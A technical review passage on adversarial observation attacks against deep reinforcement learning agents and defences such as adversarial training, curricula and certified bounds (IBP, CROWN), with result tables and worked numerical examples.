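PA-AD splits the problem in two. A learned adversary picks a target action for the victim, and a targeted FGSM attack then searches for a perturbation that produces it. With discrete actions, the adversary chooses from a short list. Against a greedy policy, the split does not weaken the attack in principle, because a perturbation affects the game only through the action it causes. In practice, the gradient search may miss a perturbation that exists, or there may be no allowed perturbation that produces the target action. Against a policy that samples its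 actions, the attacker can also choose among different action distributions, which a single target action does not specify.

The strength of a learned adversary depends on how it was trained. Andam and colleagues found, on continuous-control tasks, that the training settings that produced the strongest adversary against one agent often produced weak adversaries against another. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the adversary was badly tuned. Some defences alternate between training the policy and training a learned adversary.

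### Learning from earlier attacks

The advantage-based attack of He and colleagues, called AAT, learns from recordings of other attacks. For each policy under attack, they recorded 40,000 episodes, divided equally among FGSM, three other published attacks and random noise. From these they estimated an advantage for each perturbation, meaning how much more useful it was to the attacker than the usual perturbation in that situation. Estimates for rarely seen perturbations can be far too high, so they replaced each advantage A with

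$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

This hardly changes small values and keeps all others between −1/λ and 1/λ.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to generate perturbations from the recent history of observations, actions and perturbations, together with an advantage value. It uses three history windows, which are 5, 10 and 20 steps long by default. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that value. On Pong, this took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation, compared with 5.3 for FGSM.

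He and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games and averaged each score over ten runs. Their comparison includes the timed attacks of Kos and Song ("Skip") and Lin and colleagues ("S-T"), and TSGE, which uses a separately trained deceptive policy to guide its perturbations. The table shows the victim's score when the attacker has full access to the policy. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

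| Attack | Breakout, DQN | Breakout, PPO | Pong, DQN | Pong, PPO | Chopper Command, DQN | Chopper Command, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.83 | 426.58 | 19.83 | 21.00 | 3,556 | 3,843 |
| FGSM | 34.30 | 40.56 | −20.31 | −19.56 | 401 | 469 |
| Skip | 31.45 | 38.42 | −18.35 | −15.42 | 770 | 781 |
| S-T | 57.68 | 44.36 | −17.86 | −14.66 | 1,181 | 1,240 |
| PA-AD | 46.35 | 65.73 | −21.00 | −10.08 | 789 | 579 |
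| TSGE | 6.42 | 34.32 | −15.34 | −16.38 | 876 | 1,003 |
| AAT | 6.56 | 6.88 | −20.96 | −19.87 | 409 | 418 |

AAT comes first or a close second in every column, but its lead over FGSM is large only on Breakout. PA-AD does worse than FGSM in five of the six columns, although an adversary that plans ahead should do at least as well. He and colleagues ran PA-AD themselves, so poorly suited training settings may be the reason. Their FGSM attack may also have used more than one step, since they attribute its running time to multiple gradient steps.

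These scores are not comparable with those for a budget of 1/255 per pixel. He et al. limit the ℓ2 norm of AAT's perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows every pixel in a four-frame stack to change by 2.3 grey levels, or two pixels to change from black to white. Changing every pixel by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 0.66.

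The differences between attacks are larger when the attacker cannot see the policy's weights and must develop the attack on a substitute policy. On Pong, the DQN scored 18.38 under FGSM, but −10.31 under PA-AD and −18.34 under AAT. On Breakout, it scored 118.32 under FGSM and 28.32 under AAT. For Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, most of the published scores for this setting exactly match the full-access scores. This looks like a copying error, so those scores are not reliable evidence.

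AAT needs useful attacks to learn from. When He and colleagues trained it only on random attacks that had cut the score by less than half, the DQN on Seaquest kept 2,326 of its 2,385 points. When trained on episodes with cuts of 50 to 80%, AAT reduced the score to 367, a cut of 85%. This was a larger cut than in any of its training episodes, which supports the idea that AAT can combine the best parts of mediocre attacks.

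He et al. attribute much of AAT's strength to its use of history. In theory, an attacker who sees the full state needs no memory. But history may help in practice, because four frames do not always reveal a game's full state and a learned attack is only approximate.

The choice of attack matters most for policies with some robust training. On Pong, an adversarially trained DQN scored 17.88 without an attack, 16.08 under FGSM, −4.67 under PA-AD and −10.21 under AAT. A defender who tested only with FGSM would have judged it robust. But PA-AD was stronger than AAT against an A3C policy trained with a penalty based on Zhang and colleagues' theory, lowering the score to −3.41, compared with −1.48 under AAT.

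## Training on attacked observations

The obvious defence is to attack the agent's observations during training. Image classifiers become more robust when their training data include adversarial images with the correct labels, and researchers applied the same idea to policies. In 2017, Kos and Song trained a Pong agent on frames with weak one-step perturbations, and Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on attacked observations from several Atari games.

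### The plain recipe

DQN keeps its experience in a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which it draws random batches for its updates. Plain adversarial training changes what goes into the buffer and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone:

1. At each step, decide at random, say with probability one half, whether to attack the current frame.
2. If so, compute a perturbation against the current network and show the agent ŝ instead of s.
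3. Let the agent act on what it sees. The environment moves on from the true state and returns a reward.
4. Store the transition with the perturbed frame in it, and update the network with the usual loss.

PPO has no replay buffer, so it learns directly from a batch of attacked play.

Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents this way on four games, with half of the frames under attack, and tested them with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The table sets them beside standard DQN agents. (The standard scores for RoadRunner come from later tests of the agent that Zhang and colleagues released.)

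| Game | Standard, no attack | Standard, PGD | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0 | 25.4 | 0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 22,944 | 14 |

The training made every agent worse at the undisturbed game and brought essentially no improvement under attack. Behzadan and Munir had somewhat better results on Pong, possibly because their attack was weaker. Their training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a clear loss.

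Training on attacked observations harmed PPO even more on simulated robots with continuous actions. On Hopper, its score without attacks fell from 3,168 to 174 when half of the training steps were attacked, and to 6 when all of them were. The attack used in training was the one that lowers V(ŝ), which is weak but was still enough to make training fail.

### Three suspected causes

An agent's training data come from its own play, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs. A Pong agent that loses nearly every rally fills its buffer with lost points and has few won points to learn from. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attacks during training can prevent learning altogether, especially when inputs are as large as Atari frames.

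The targets also change during training. A picture of a cat keeps its label, but DQN's target includes the network's own estimate for the next frame, which the attack may distort too. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 10 gave a target of 10.9. If a perturbation of the next frame lowers the best value there to 8, the target falls to 8.92, even though the action and its consequences are the same. Each update also changes the network, so stored perturbations computed against earlier versions gradually become less effective.

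The third possible cause is an attack so strong that it leaves the agent nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. If the attacker can scramble its observations on the bridge, the agent may never get across and so never receive the reward it needs to learn how. In some cases no policy could cross under such an attack, and in others a good policy could but the current one can't yet. Only the second kind of case can explain the failure on Pong, because agents trained in other ways have since scored 21 there under the same attack.

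Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not separate these causes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) provides some evidence. Wu and Vorobeychik started adversarial training from a DQN that could already play, and kept a term in the loss for unperturbed frames. Their Pong agent still scored 20.8 without an attack, and the Freeway and BankHeist agents kept nearly all of their ordinary scores, so the loss of ordinary skill looks avoidable. Robustness is harder to achieve, and it remained poor at larger budgets.

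### A robust student beside an ordinary Q-network

Fischer and colleagues keep the perturbations away from the Q-values. Their Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN) has two networks with the same architecture. One is a Q-network Q, which learns with the ordinary DQN loss. The other is a student S, which plays the game during training and is the network they deploy afterwards. The student learns to choose, on a perturbed frame, the action that Q prefers on the clean one:

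$$L_S = -\log \sigma_{a^*}\big(S(\hat s)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here σ is the softmax, and ŝ comes from a one-step attack on the student. Suppose the first action has the highest Q-value, and the attack moves the student's logits from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 to 1.49, 1.51 and 0. The student's probability for the first action falls from 0.665 to 0.445, so the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.81. Training then raises the first logit at the perturbed frame. This is close to ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, with labels taken from Q.

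The labels still change as Q learns, so the student must keep adjusting to them. The student also gathers the data, so a student that plays badly can still leave Q with too little useful experience. Fischer and colleagues cite proofs that Q-learning finds the right values if exploration is random enough, but those proofs do not generally apply to neural networks.

RS-DQN needs one extra network and two updates per training step instead of one, but no extra frames. Fischer and colleagues trained each agent for 4 million frames and averaged its score over 15 games, using a test attack of four gradient steps with a budget of about 1/255.

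| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, PGD | RS-DQN, no attack | RS-DQN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 |

This is a large improvement on the plain recipe, with a modest loss on Freeway and Pong. The last two rows are weaker evidence because agents in these games usually mastered only the first level and so scored far below Zhang and colleagues' standard DQN. On Bank Heist, the standard deviation of the robust agent's unattacked score (165) also exceeded its mean.

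The student's loss treats every departure from Q's preferred action as equally bad, even when the alternative is just as good. A low loss shows only that the student resists the perturbations that the one-step attack found. A second version of RS-DQN replaces the attack with computed bounds on the student's outputs, which can prove that no allowed perturbation changes its action in a given state. On Pong, however, this version's unattacked score fell to 5.1.

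### Alternating with a learned adversary

RS-DQN trains on an attack computed from the current frame alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead proposes training against an adversary that plans ahead. Its method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), switches between two phases. The first freezes the agent and trains the adversary, using the negative of the agent's reward. The second freezes the adversary and trains the agent on the resulting trajectories. PPO can update both.

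The adversary is a second reinforcement learning agent with its own network, and it needs its own experience of the game. Andam and colleagues estimate that the adversary roughly doubles the computation required.

Like ATLA, PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an adversary, but it uses the PA-AD adversary, which only has to pick a target action instead of a whole perturbed observation. It still requires training a second agent and collecting extra experience.

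*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compares the original ATLA with PA-ATLA only on simulated robots with continuous actions, so its results don't measure how much either method would help an Atari agent. PA-ATLA agents were generally more robust. Each type of agent did better than the other against the kind of adversary it had trained with, but the PA-ATLA agents' margin was much larger. PA-ATLA also reached robust policies faster when computing time was limited.

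*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* warns that an agent may adapt to the specific type of attacker it meets in training. The three-state ring from earlier is an extreme example. The agent starts with the best ordinary policy, and the first adversary learns to reduce the agent's return to 0 by showing it state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise. The agent then adapts to these false observations by learning to move when it sees state 2 and stay when it sees state 1, which earns it the full 100 again.

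But the adversary can now show state 1 correctly and show state 2 in both of the other states. The agent then stays in state 1 and moves in states 2 and 3, so its return is 0 again. Retraining brings back the original policy, which the first adversary defeats, and the cycle can continue forever. After each round of retraining, the agent performs perfectly against the adversary it has just trained with, but its worst-case return is still 0.

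In practice, ATLA takes small steps and does not fully train each side before switching to the other, which may damp such cycles. The agent might even move towards the random policy that the attacker cannot exploit. But the procedure does not guarantee this, and a good score against the last adversary does not limit how far a new one could lower it.

### Raising the budget as the agent copes

Wu and Vorobeychik's method, bootstrapped opportunistic adversarial curriculum learning (BCL), strengthens the attack during training by raising its budget in steps of 1/255. At each budget, it runs adversarial training several times from the best agent so far and keeps the resulting agent with the highest selection score. This score adds the agent's ordinary score, measured without an attack, to the average of its scores under attack at the current and previous budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik found the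 ordinary score crucial because agents that played well without an attack were also more stable in later rounds.

A more opportunistic version also tests the winning policy at higher attack budgets and skips those it already withstands. It stops repeating runs at a budget once one is good enough.

Within a run, the buffer stores the clean transition and a perturbation δ side by side. Write y for the usual DQN target, computed from the clean next frame. The loss for one transition is

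$$L = \kappa\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)^2 + (1-\kappa)\Big[\big(y - Q(s+\delta,a)\big)^2 + \sum_{b\neq a}\big(Q(s,b) - Q(s+\delta,b)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The bracket penalizes the difference between the chosen action's value on the perturbed frame and the target, and any change the perturbation makes to the other actions' values. With a target of 10.9 and a clean estimate of 10.5, the ordinary loss is 0.16. Suppose there is one other action, and the perturbation lowers the chosen action's value to 9.5 and raises the other's from 10 to 10.8. The bracket is then 1.96 + 0.64 = 2.60, and with κ = 0.8 the whole loss is about 0.65.

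The training attack takes a single gradient step from a random starting point to steer the agent toward actions with low Q-values. Wu and Vorobeychik save time by reusing each stored perturbation, but they cut the replay buffer from 200,000 transitions to 50,000 so that old perturbations are discarded sooner.

They started from an agent that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained with certified bounds, which could withstand attacks with a budget of 3/255. For comparison, they trained some agents at one fixed budget and others with a naive curriculum that raises the budget after every run, regardless of the result. Each score below is the lowest of an agent's average scores under four attacks, for the median of three independent repetitions.

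| Training | Pong, no attack | Pong, 10/255 | Pong, 25/255 | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, 5/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1,325.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed budget | 20.8 | 9.9 | −21.0 | 1,271.0 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Naive curriculum | 21.0 | 20.4 | −21.0 | 1,311.0 | 245.0 | 0 |
| BCL without skipping | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1,285.5 | 1,143.5 | 250.5 |
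| BCL with skipping | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 1,307.5 | 1,095.5 | 586.5 |

A budget of 25/255 is about a tenth of the range from black to white and easily visible on the screen, so near-perfect play under such attacks is striking. The simpler methods were also less stable than their medians suggest. Three repetitions of the naive curriculum on Pong scored −21.0, 20.4 and 21.0 at 10/255, which helps explain why choosing the best of several runs might matter so much.

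BCL needs no additional network, but it needs many more frames, with each run taking 4.5 million. On Pong, the version without skipping trains three times at each of 22 budgets, for a total of 66 runs and about 297 million frames. Skipping reduces this to an average of 19.3 runs, or about 87 million frames. The naive curriculum used 25 runs, so computing time alone cannot explain BCL's advantage over it. The starting point might explain part of the advantage, since BCL began with a DQN that was already robust and the naive curriculum began with a standard one.

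One of the fixed-budget agents shows that this training can fail against an attack the agent wasn't trained on. The agent, which plays Pong, was trained at 25/255 with the one-step attack. It scored 19.6 when Wu and Vorobeychik tested it with the same attack and budget, but −21 under thirty-step PGD.

Using four attacks reduces this problem without removing it. A Freeway agent trained with a naive curriculum on certified bounds scored 9.7 at a budget of 10/255 and 18.0 at 20/255. An attacker with the larger budget can use any perturbation the smaller one allows, so a competent attack at 20/255 should have lowered the score to about 9.7 or less. Wu and Vorobeychik also found gradients near zero almost everywhere in one of their Pong agents, which gives gradient attacks almost no direction to follow. Like other scores measured under attack, BCL's scores at large budgets are upper bounds on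 the worst-case return, and some may be loose.

With PPO, by contrast, Wu and Vorobeychik found adversarial training on two ProcGen games stable enough that one run per budget was enough. The table shows scores on the training levels under thirty-step PGD, with Fruitbot at 20/255 and Jumper at 40/255.

| Training | Fruitbot, no attack | Fruitbot, PGD | Jumper, no attack | Jumper, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
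| Standard PPO | 30.2 | −0.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| One fixed budget | 31.1 | 24.4 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| BCL with skipping, from standard PPO | 32.1 | 24.2 | 8.7 to 9.1 | 6.0 to 7.8 |

The ranges for Jumper cover three repetitions. On Fruitbot, training at one fixed budget did as well as the curriculum and slightly improved the ordinary score. The curriculum did better than fixed-budget training only on Jumper, where it took four runs of 25 million steps. So adversarial training can work in reinforcement learning, including with PPO, despite the collapse on Hopper. Wu and Vorobeychik's loss keeps a term for clean observations, which may partly explain why their results differ from those on Hopper, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

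### Leaving enough reward within reach

A curriculum uses the same budget in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes instead to vary the strength of the attack from state to state, so that it is gentle on the bridge and harsh in the open field. For each state and action, let Q_nom be the best return attainable without an attack, and Q_worst the best return attainable against the strongest attack in the allowed set. An attack is admissible if some policy adapted to it can still achieve

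$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nom}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that must remain attainable. If the best return is 10 without an attack and 0 in the worst case, α = 0.6 permits only attacks under which some policy could still achieve a return of at least 6.

α also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid, and lower values make it more cautious. Roughly, a safer route becomes preferable when the reward it gains in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the reward it loses in normal play. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 1 point in normal play is worth taking if it gains more than 1.5 points in the worst case.

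These quantities are impossible to compute exactly for a large task, so the practical version replaces the best policy with a lagged copy of the agent and trains two extra Q-networks to predict the return at different attack strengths. At each step it tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that the predictions allow. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit, so that the Q-networks are trained on the whole range. The Q-networks learn from the agent's own training transitions and require no separate data collection.

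The only deep-learning experiments are on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions. Each run fine-tunes an already trained agent for 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained at one constant attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Agents trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random were robust to a wider range of strengths. Agents trained with the reward-preserving rule at α = 0.6 did better than both, with and without an attack.

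It is unclear how well this would carry over to discrete actions. As the attack grows, a greedy policy's return changes in jumps when an action switches. In a critical state, even the strongest admissible attack might not change the action.

Even with perfect estimates, the rule would guarantee only that a good enough policy exists for the attacks used in training, not that the agent will find it. An attacker at test time also has no reason to use attacks that still let the agent earn reward.

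## From a perturbed input to bounds on logits and action probabilities

A failed attack does not prove that a policy is safe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example from image classification. A gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts did not change a small network's classification of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

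Bounding methods compute limits that no allowed perturbation can push the network's output beyond. Exact limits can be computed for networks of moderate size, but the computation is slow. Gowal and colleagues allowed a commercial solver up to ten minutes per image. A policy needs limits at every step of a game, so most researchers use faster methods, whose limits are correct but wider than the exact ones.

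### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Take a small network with two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and a perturbation budget of 0.1, so that each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes

$$u_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and a ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which gives h₁ and h₂. The last layer computes three logits:

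$$z_1 = 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad z_2 = h_1, \qquad z_3 = h_2$$

Without a perturbation, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, as in the running example.

For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, IBP describes each interval by its midpoint μ and its radius r. The layer's outputs then have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values are there because an attacker can move each input in whichever direction does more harm. In the first layer both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so u₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and u₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each interval. This leaves h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and raises the lower limit of h₂ to 0.

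The two inputs to the last layer have midpoints of 1.0 and 0.1 and radii of 0.2 and 0.1. The first logit has a midpoint of 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 and a radius of 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between 1.4 and 2.4. The second lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the third between 0 and 0.2.

Computing these bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the intervals are too wide. The lower limit of 1.4 on the first logit comes from setting h₁ to 0.8 and h₂ to 0.2. These values can't occur together, because h₁ is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₂ is 0.2 only when the first input is 0.6. The logit's true minimum is 1.6. IBP discards such dependencies at every layer, so the excess width usually grows with depth.

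### The test for a certified action

An action is certified if the lower bound on its logit exceeds the upper bound on every other action's logit. A greedy policy then takes this action under every allowed perturbation. The small network meets this condition because 1.4 exceeds 1.2. In the running example, if every logit is uncertain by ±0.3, the first action is certified because its lower bound is 1.7 and the second action's upper bound is 1.3. With an uncertainty of ±0.6, it is not certified, because the lower bound falls to 1.4 and the upper bound rises to 1.6. When all logits are equally uncertain, the top action is certified if the uncertainty is less than half the gap between the top two logits. The same test works on a DQN's Q-values.

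An action can fail the test even if no allowed perturbation changes it, because the intervals may be too wide. Zhang and colleagues used gradient attacks to train one DQN to keep its preferred action. It scored the maximum of 21 on Pong under their attack, yet their bounds certified none of its actions. A DQN they trained on the bounds themselves also scored 21 under attack, and Oikarinen and colleagues later found that all of its actions on Pong were certified. Gowal and colleagues similarly found that training image classifiers on IBP's bounds produced networks for which those bounds were tight.

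A better calculation can also narrow the limits without any retraining. The greedy action depends only on the gaps between logits, and in the small network the gap between the first two is

$$z_1 - z_2 = (2h_1 - h_2) - h_1 = h_1 - h_2$$

The difference between the two logits is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Subtracting the second logit's upper limit from the first's lower limit gives only 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, because that calculation uses 0.8 for h₁ in the first logit and 1.2 for the same h₁ in the second. Gowal and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by subtracting one action's weights from the other's before applying the intervals. This adds little computation when there are only a few actions.

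Bounding the gaps between logits also suits the softmax, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. When both inputs are 0.4, the small network's logits are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.0. Raising the first input to 0.6 changes them to 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, but the action probabilities stay the same because every logit rises by 0.2. Bounds on the gaps exclude this shift, which separate intervals for each logit would include as uncertainty.

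### What linear relaxation adds and costs

IBP still treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Linear relaxation keeps track of how both depend on the inputs, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input u lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, its output is never above the line that joins the two ends of its graph:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) \le \frac{m}{m-l}\,(u - l)$$

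Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU. If the input u cannot be negative, the ReLU returns it unchanged and needs no approximation.

CROWN, a widely used method of this type, starts from the quantity of interest and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. In the small network h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Therefore

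$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 \;=\; 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1$$

This is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, so the gap is at least 0.7. The table compares the methods on this network. The last column gives the budget below which each method certifies the first action.

| Method | Lower limit on the gap at ε = 0.1 | Certifies the action below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, separate logits | 0.2 | ε = 0.125 |
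| IBP, gaps between logits | 0.6 | ε = 0.25 |
| CROWN | 0.7 | ε = 0.33 |
| Exact calculation | 0.8 | ε = 0.5 |

In a deeper network, CROWN needs limits l and m for every hidden unit, and it finds them by the same backward substitution, starting from each unit in turn. The number of layer-by-layer steps therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, and a convolutional layer can have thousands of units. CROWN-IBP takes the limits on hidden units from IBP and substitutes backwards only once, from the outputs. Its bounds are usually between those of IBP and CROWN in tightness. With a single hidden layer it matches CROWN, because IBP is exact for the first linear layer.

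Zhang and colleagues say that efficient relaxations are only a constant factor slower than an ordinary run of the network. On simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues' IBP-based training took about two thirds as long as Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP training, although the two methods also used different losses.

Training with tighter bounds does not always produce a better policy. Oikarinen and colleagues trained DQN agents with the same loss and either IBP or CROWN-IBP bounds, at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and tested them under a gradient attack.

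| Game | IBP, no attack | IBP, 5/255 | CROWN-IBP, no attack | CROWN-IBP, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.2 | 29.1 | 34.0 | 25.75 |
| BankHeist | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 1,337.5 | 1,328.5 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 23,820 | 35,240 | 18,315 |

(For the IBP agent on BankHeist at 5/255, the table takes the score from their main results. Their comparison of the two methods has 1,348 there, which is the main results' score for 3/255.)

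CROWN-IBP does clearly worse on RoadRunner and has an advantage under attack only on BankHeist. The choice of bounding method matters more with another loss. When Oikarinen and colleagues combined IBP with Zhang and colleagues' penalty for changed actions, the BankHeist agent scored 0 even without an attack.

### Probability intervals

A policy that samples its actions needs limits on probabilities. Raising an action's own logit makes the action more likely, and raising any other logit makes it less likely. An action's lowest probability therefore combines its own lower logit with the upper logits of all the others, and its highest probability does the reverse. With lower limits l and upper limits m on the logits,

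$$\underline{\pi}_a = \frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{m_b}}, \qquad \overline{\pi}_a = \frac{e^{m_a}}{e^{m_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{l_b}}$$

In the running example with logits uncertain by 0.3, the first action is least likely when the logits are 1.7, 1.3 and 0.3. The exponentials are 5.47, 3.67 and 1.35, so the first action's lowest probability is 5.47 / (5.47 + 3.67 + 1.35) = 0.522.

| Action | Logit | Probability | Lowest | Highest |
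|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.522 | 0.784 |
| Second | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.371 |
| Third | 0.0 ± 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.153 |

No perturbation can produce all the lowest probabilities at once, since they add up to 0.725 and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues use such limits to bound the training losses of A3C and PPO, where only the probability of the sampled action matters.

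The certified-action test should use logits or logit gaps, because probability intervals can overlap even when the action cannot change. At an uncertainty of 0.49, the first action's lower logit of 1.51 exceeds the second's upper logit of 1.49, but the first action's lowest probability (0.427) is below the second's highest (0.463). The probability intervals overlap because the first value is computed with the third logit at its highest and the second with it at its lowest.

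Gaps help here too. If g_b is a lower limit on the gap between action a and action b, then

$$\pi_a \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{-g_b}}$$

For the small network, bounding the gaps between logits instead of each logit separately raises the lower bound on the first action's probability from 0.472 to 0.541 with IBP and 0.574 with CROWN. The true minimum is 0.606.

### How far the whole distribution can move

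The bound on lost return uses the total variation distance, which covers all actions at once. Suppose a perturbation changes each logit z_a by an amount d_a between −δ and δ. The softmax then turns the old probabilities π into

$$\pi'_a = \frac{\pi_a e^{d_a}}{\sum_b \pi_b e^{d_b}}$$

Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \log \sum_b \pi_b e^{d_b} - \sum_a \pi_a d_a$$

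Here d acts as a random variable that takes the value d_a with probability π_a. By Hoeffding's lemma, this expression is at most w²/8 for a random variable confined to an interval of width w. The width here is 2δ, so the divergence is at most δ²/2, or 0.045 at δ = 0.3.

Total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of actions. Consider the odds of such a group, meaning its probability divided by the probability of all the other actions. The perturbation can multiply the numerator by at most e^δ and the denominator by at least e^−δ, so the odds grow by a factor of at most e^2δ. The largest rise in probability that this permits is from 1/(1 + e^δ) to 1/(1 + e^−δ). The difference is

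$$D_{TV}(\pi, \pi') \le \tanh(\delta/2)$$

At δ = 0.3, this is a rise in probability from 0.426 to 0.574, a total variation distance of 0.149. The earlier inequality D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2) gives almost the same limit, δ/2 = 0.15. Both bounds are close to the actual worst case in the running example, where the most damaging change lowers the first logit by 0.3 and raises the others by 0.3, giving a KL divergence of 0.042 and a total variation distance of 0.144.

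If a calculation bounds the gaps between logits directly, w can be the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. The two bounds then become w²/8 and tanh(w/4), and shifting all logits by the same amount does not affect them.

These distances are still far too large for the bound on return to be informative. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the distance must be below about 0.01, which requires δ below about 0.02. At δ = 0.3, the bound allows a loss of about 2,900, although the largest possible loss is 200. A greedy policy with the same logits loses nothing in this state because its action is certified.

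Dividing all logits by 15 would reduce δ from 0.3 to 0.02. But the probabilities in the running example would then be 0.356, 0.333 and 0.311, so the policy would choose almost at random. This rescaling doesn't change the result of the certified-action test, because it shrinks the logit gaps and their uncertainties by the same factor.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the logits when both changes are measured in the same ℓp norm, and that no smaller constant works. So if no logit changes by more than δ, no action's probability changes by more than δ/2. Multiplying the logits by λ before applying softmax raises or lowers the constant to λ/2. Nair tested this on PPO policies for two simple control tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, by adding small random changes to the logits in 25,000 states. On CartPole with λ = 4, the measured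 constant reached 1.9996, against a limit of 2.

### Pruning and the certificate

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) combine a bound on a network's sensitivity with Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost return, and examine how pruning affects the combined bound.

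Each linear layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a certain factor, its spectral norm. Multiplying these factors limits how far the logits can move, provided the activation functions do not stretch changes, as is true of ReLU. Pedley and colleagues replace each spectral norm with a larger quantity that is easier to analyse:

$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

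The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest sums of absolute weights in any column and any row. For a categorical policy, their certificate is then

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tilde L\,\epsilon$$

with the same α as in Zhang and colleagues' bound. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of the three norms, so pruning cannot increase the right-hand side.

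The constant of 1/4 is too small for the ℓ2 norm, which Pedley and colleagues' proof uses to measure the change in logits. If two equal logits of 0 become 0.1 and −0.1, the ℓ2 change is 0.141 and the formula gives a maximum distance of 0.035, but the actual distance is 0.050. Nair's theorem implies that 1/4 would be correct for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. For the ℓ2 norm, the bound tanh(w/4) gives a constant of √2/4, or about 0.354, because w is at most √2 times the ℓ2 change. This correction makes the certificate about 41% larger but does not affect the argument about pruning.

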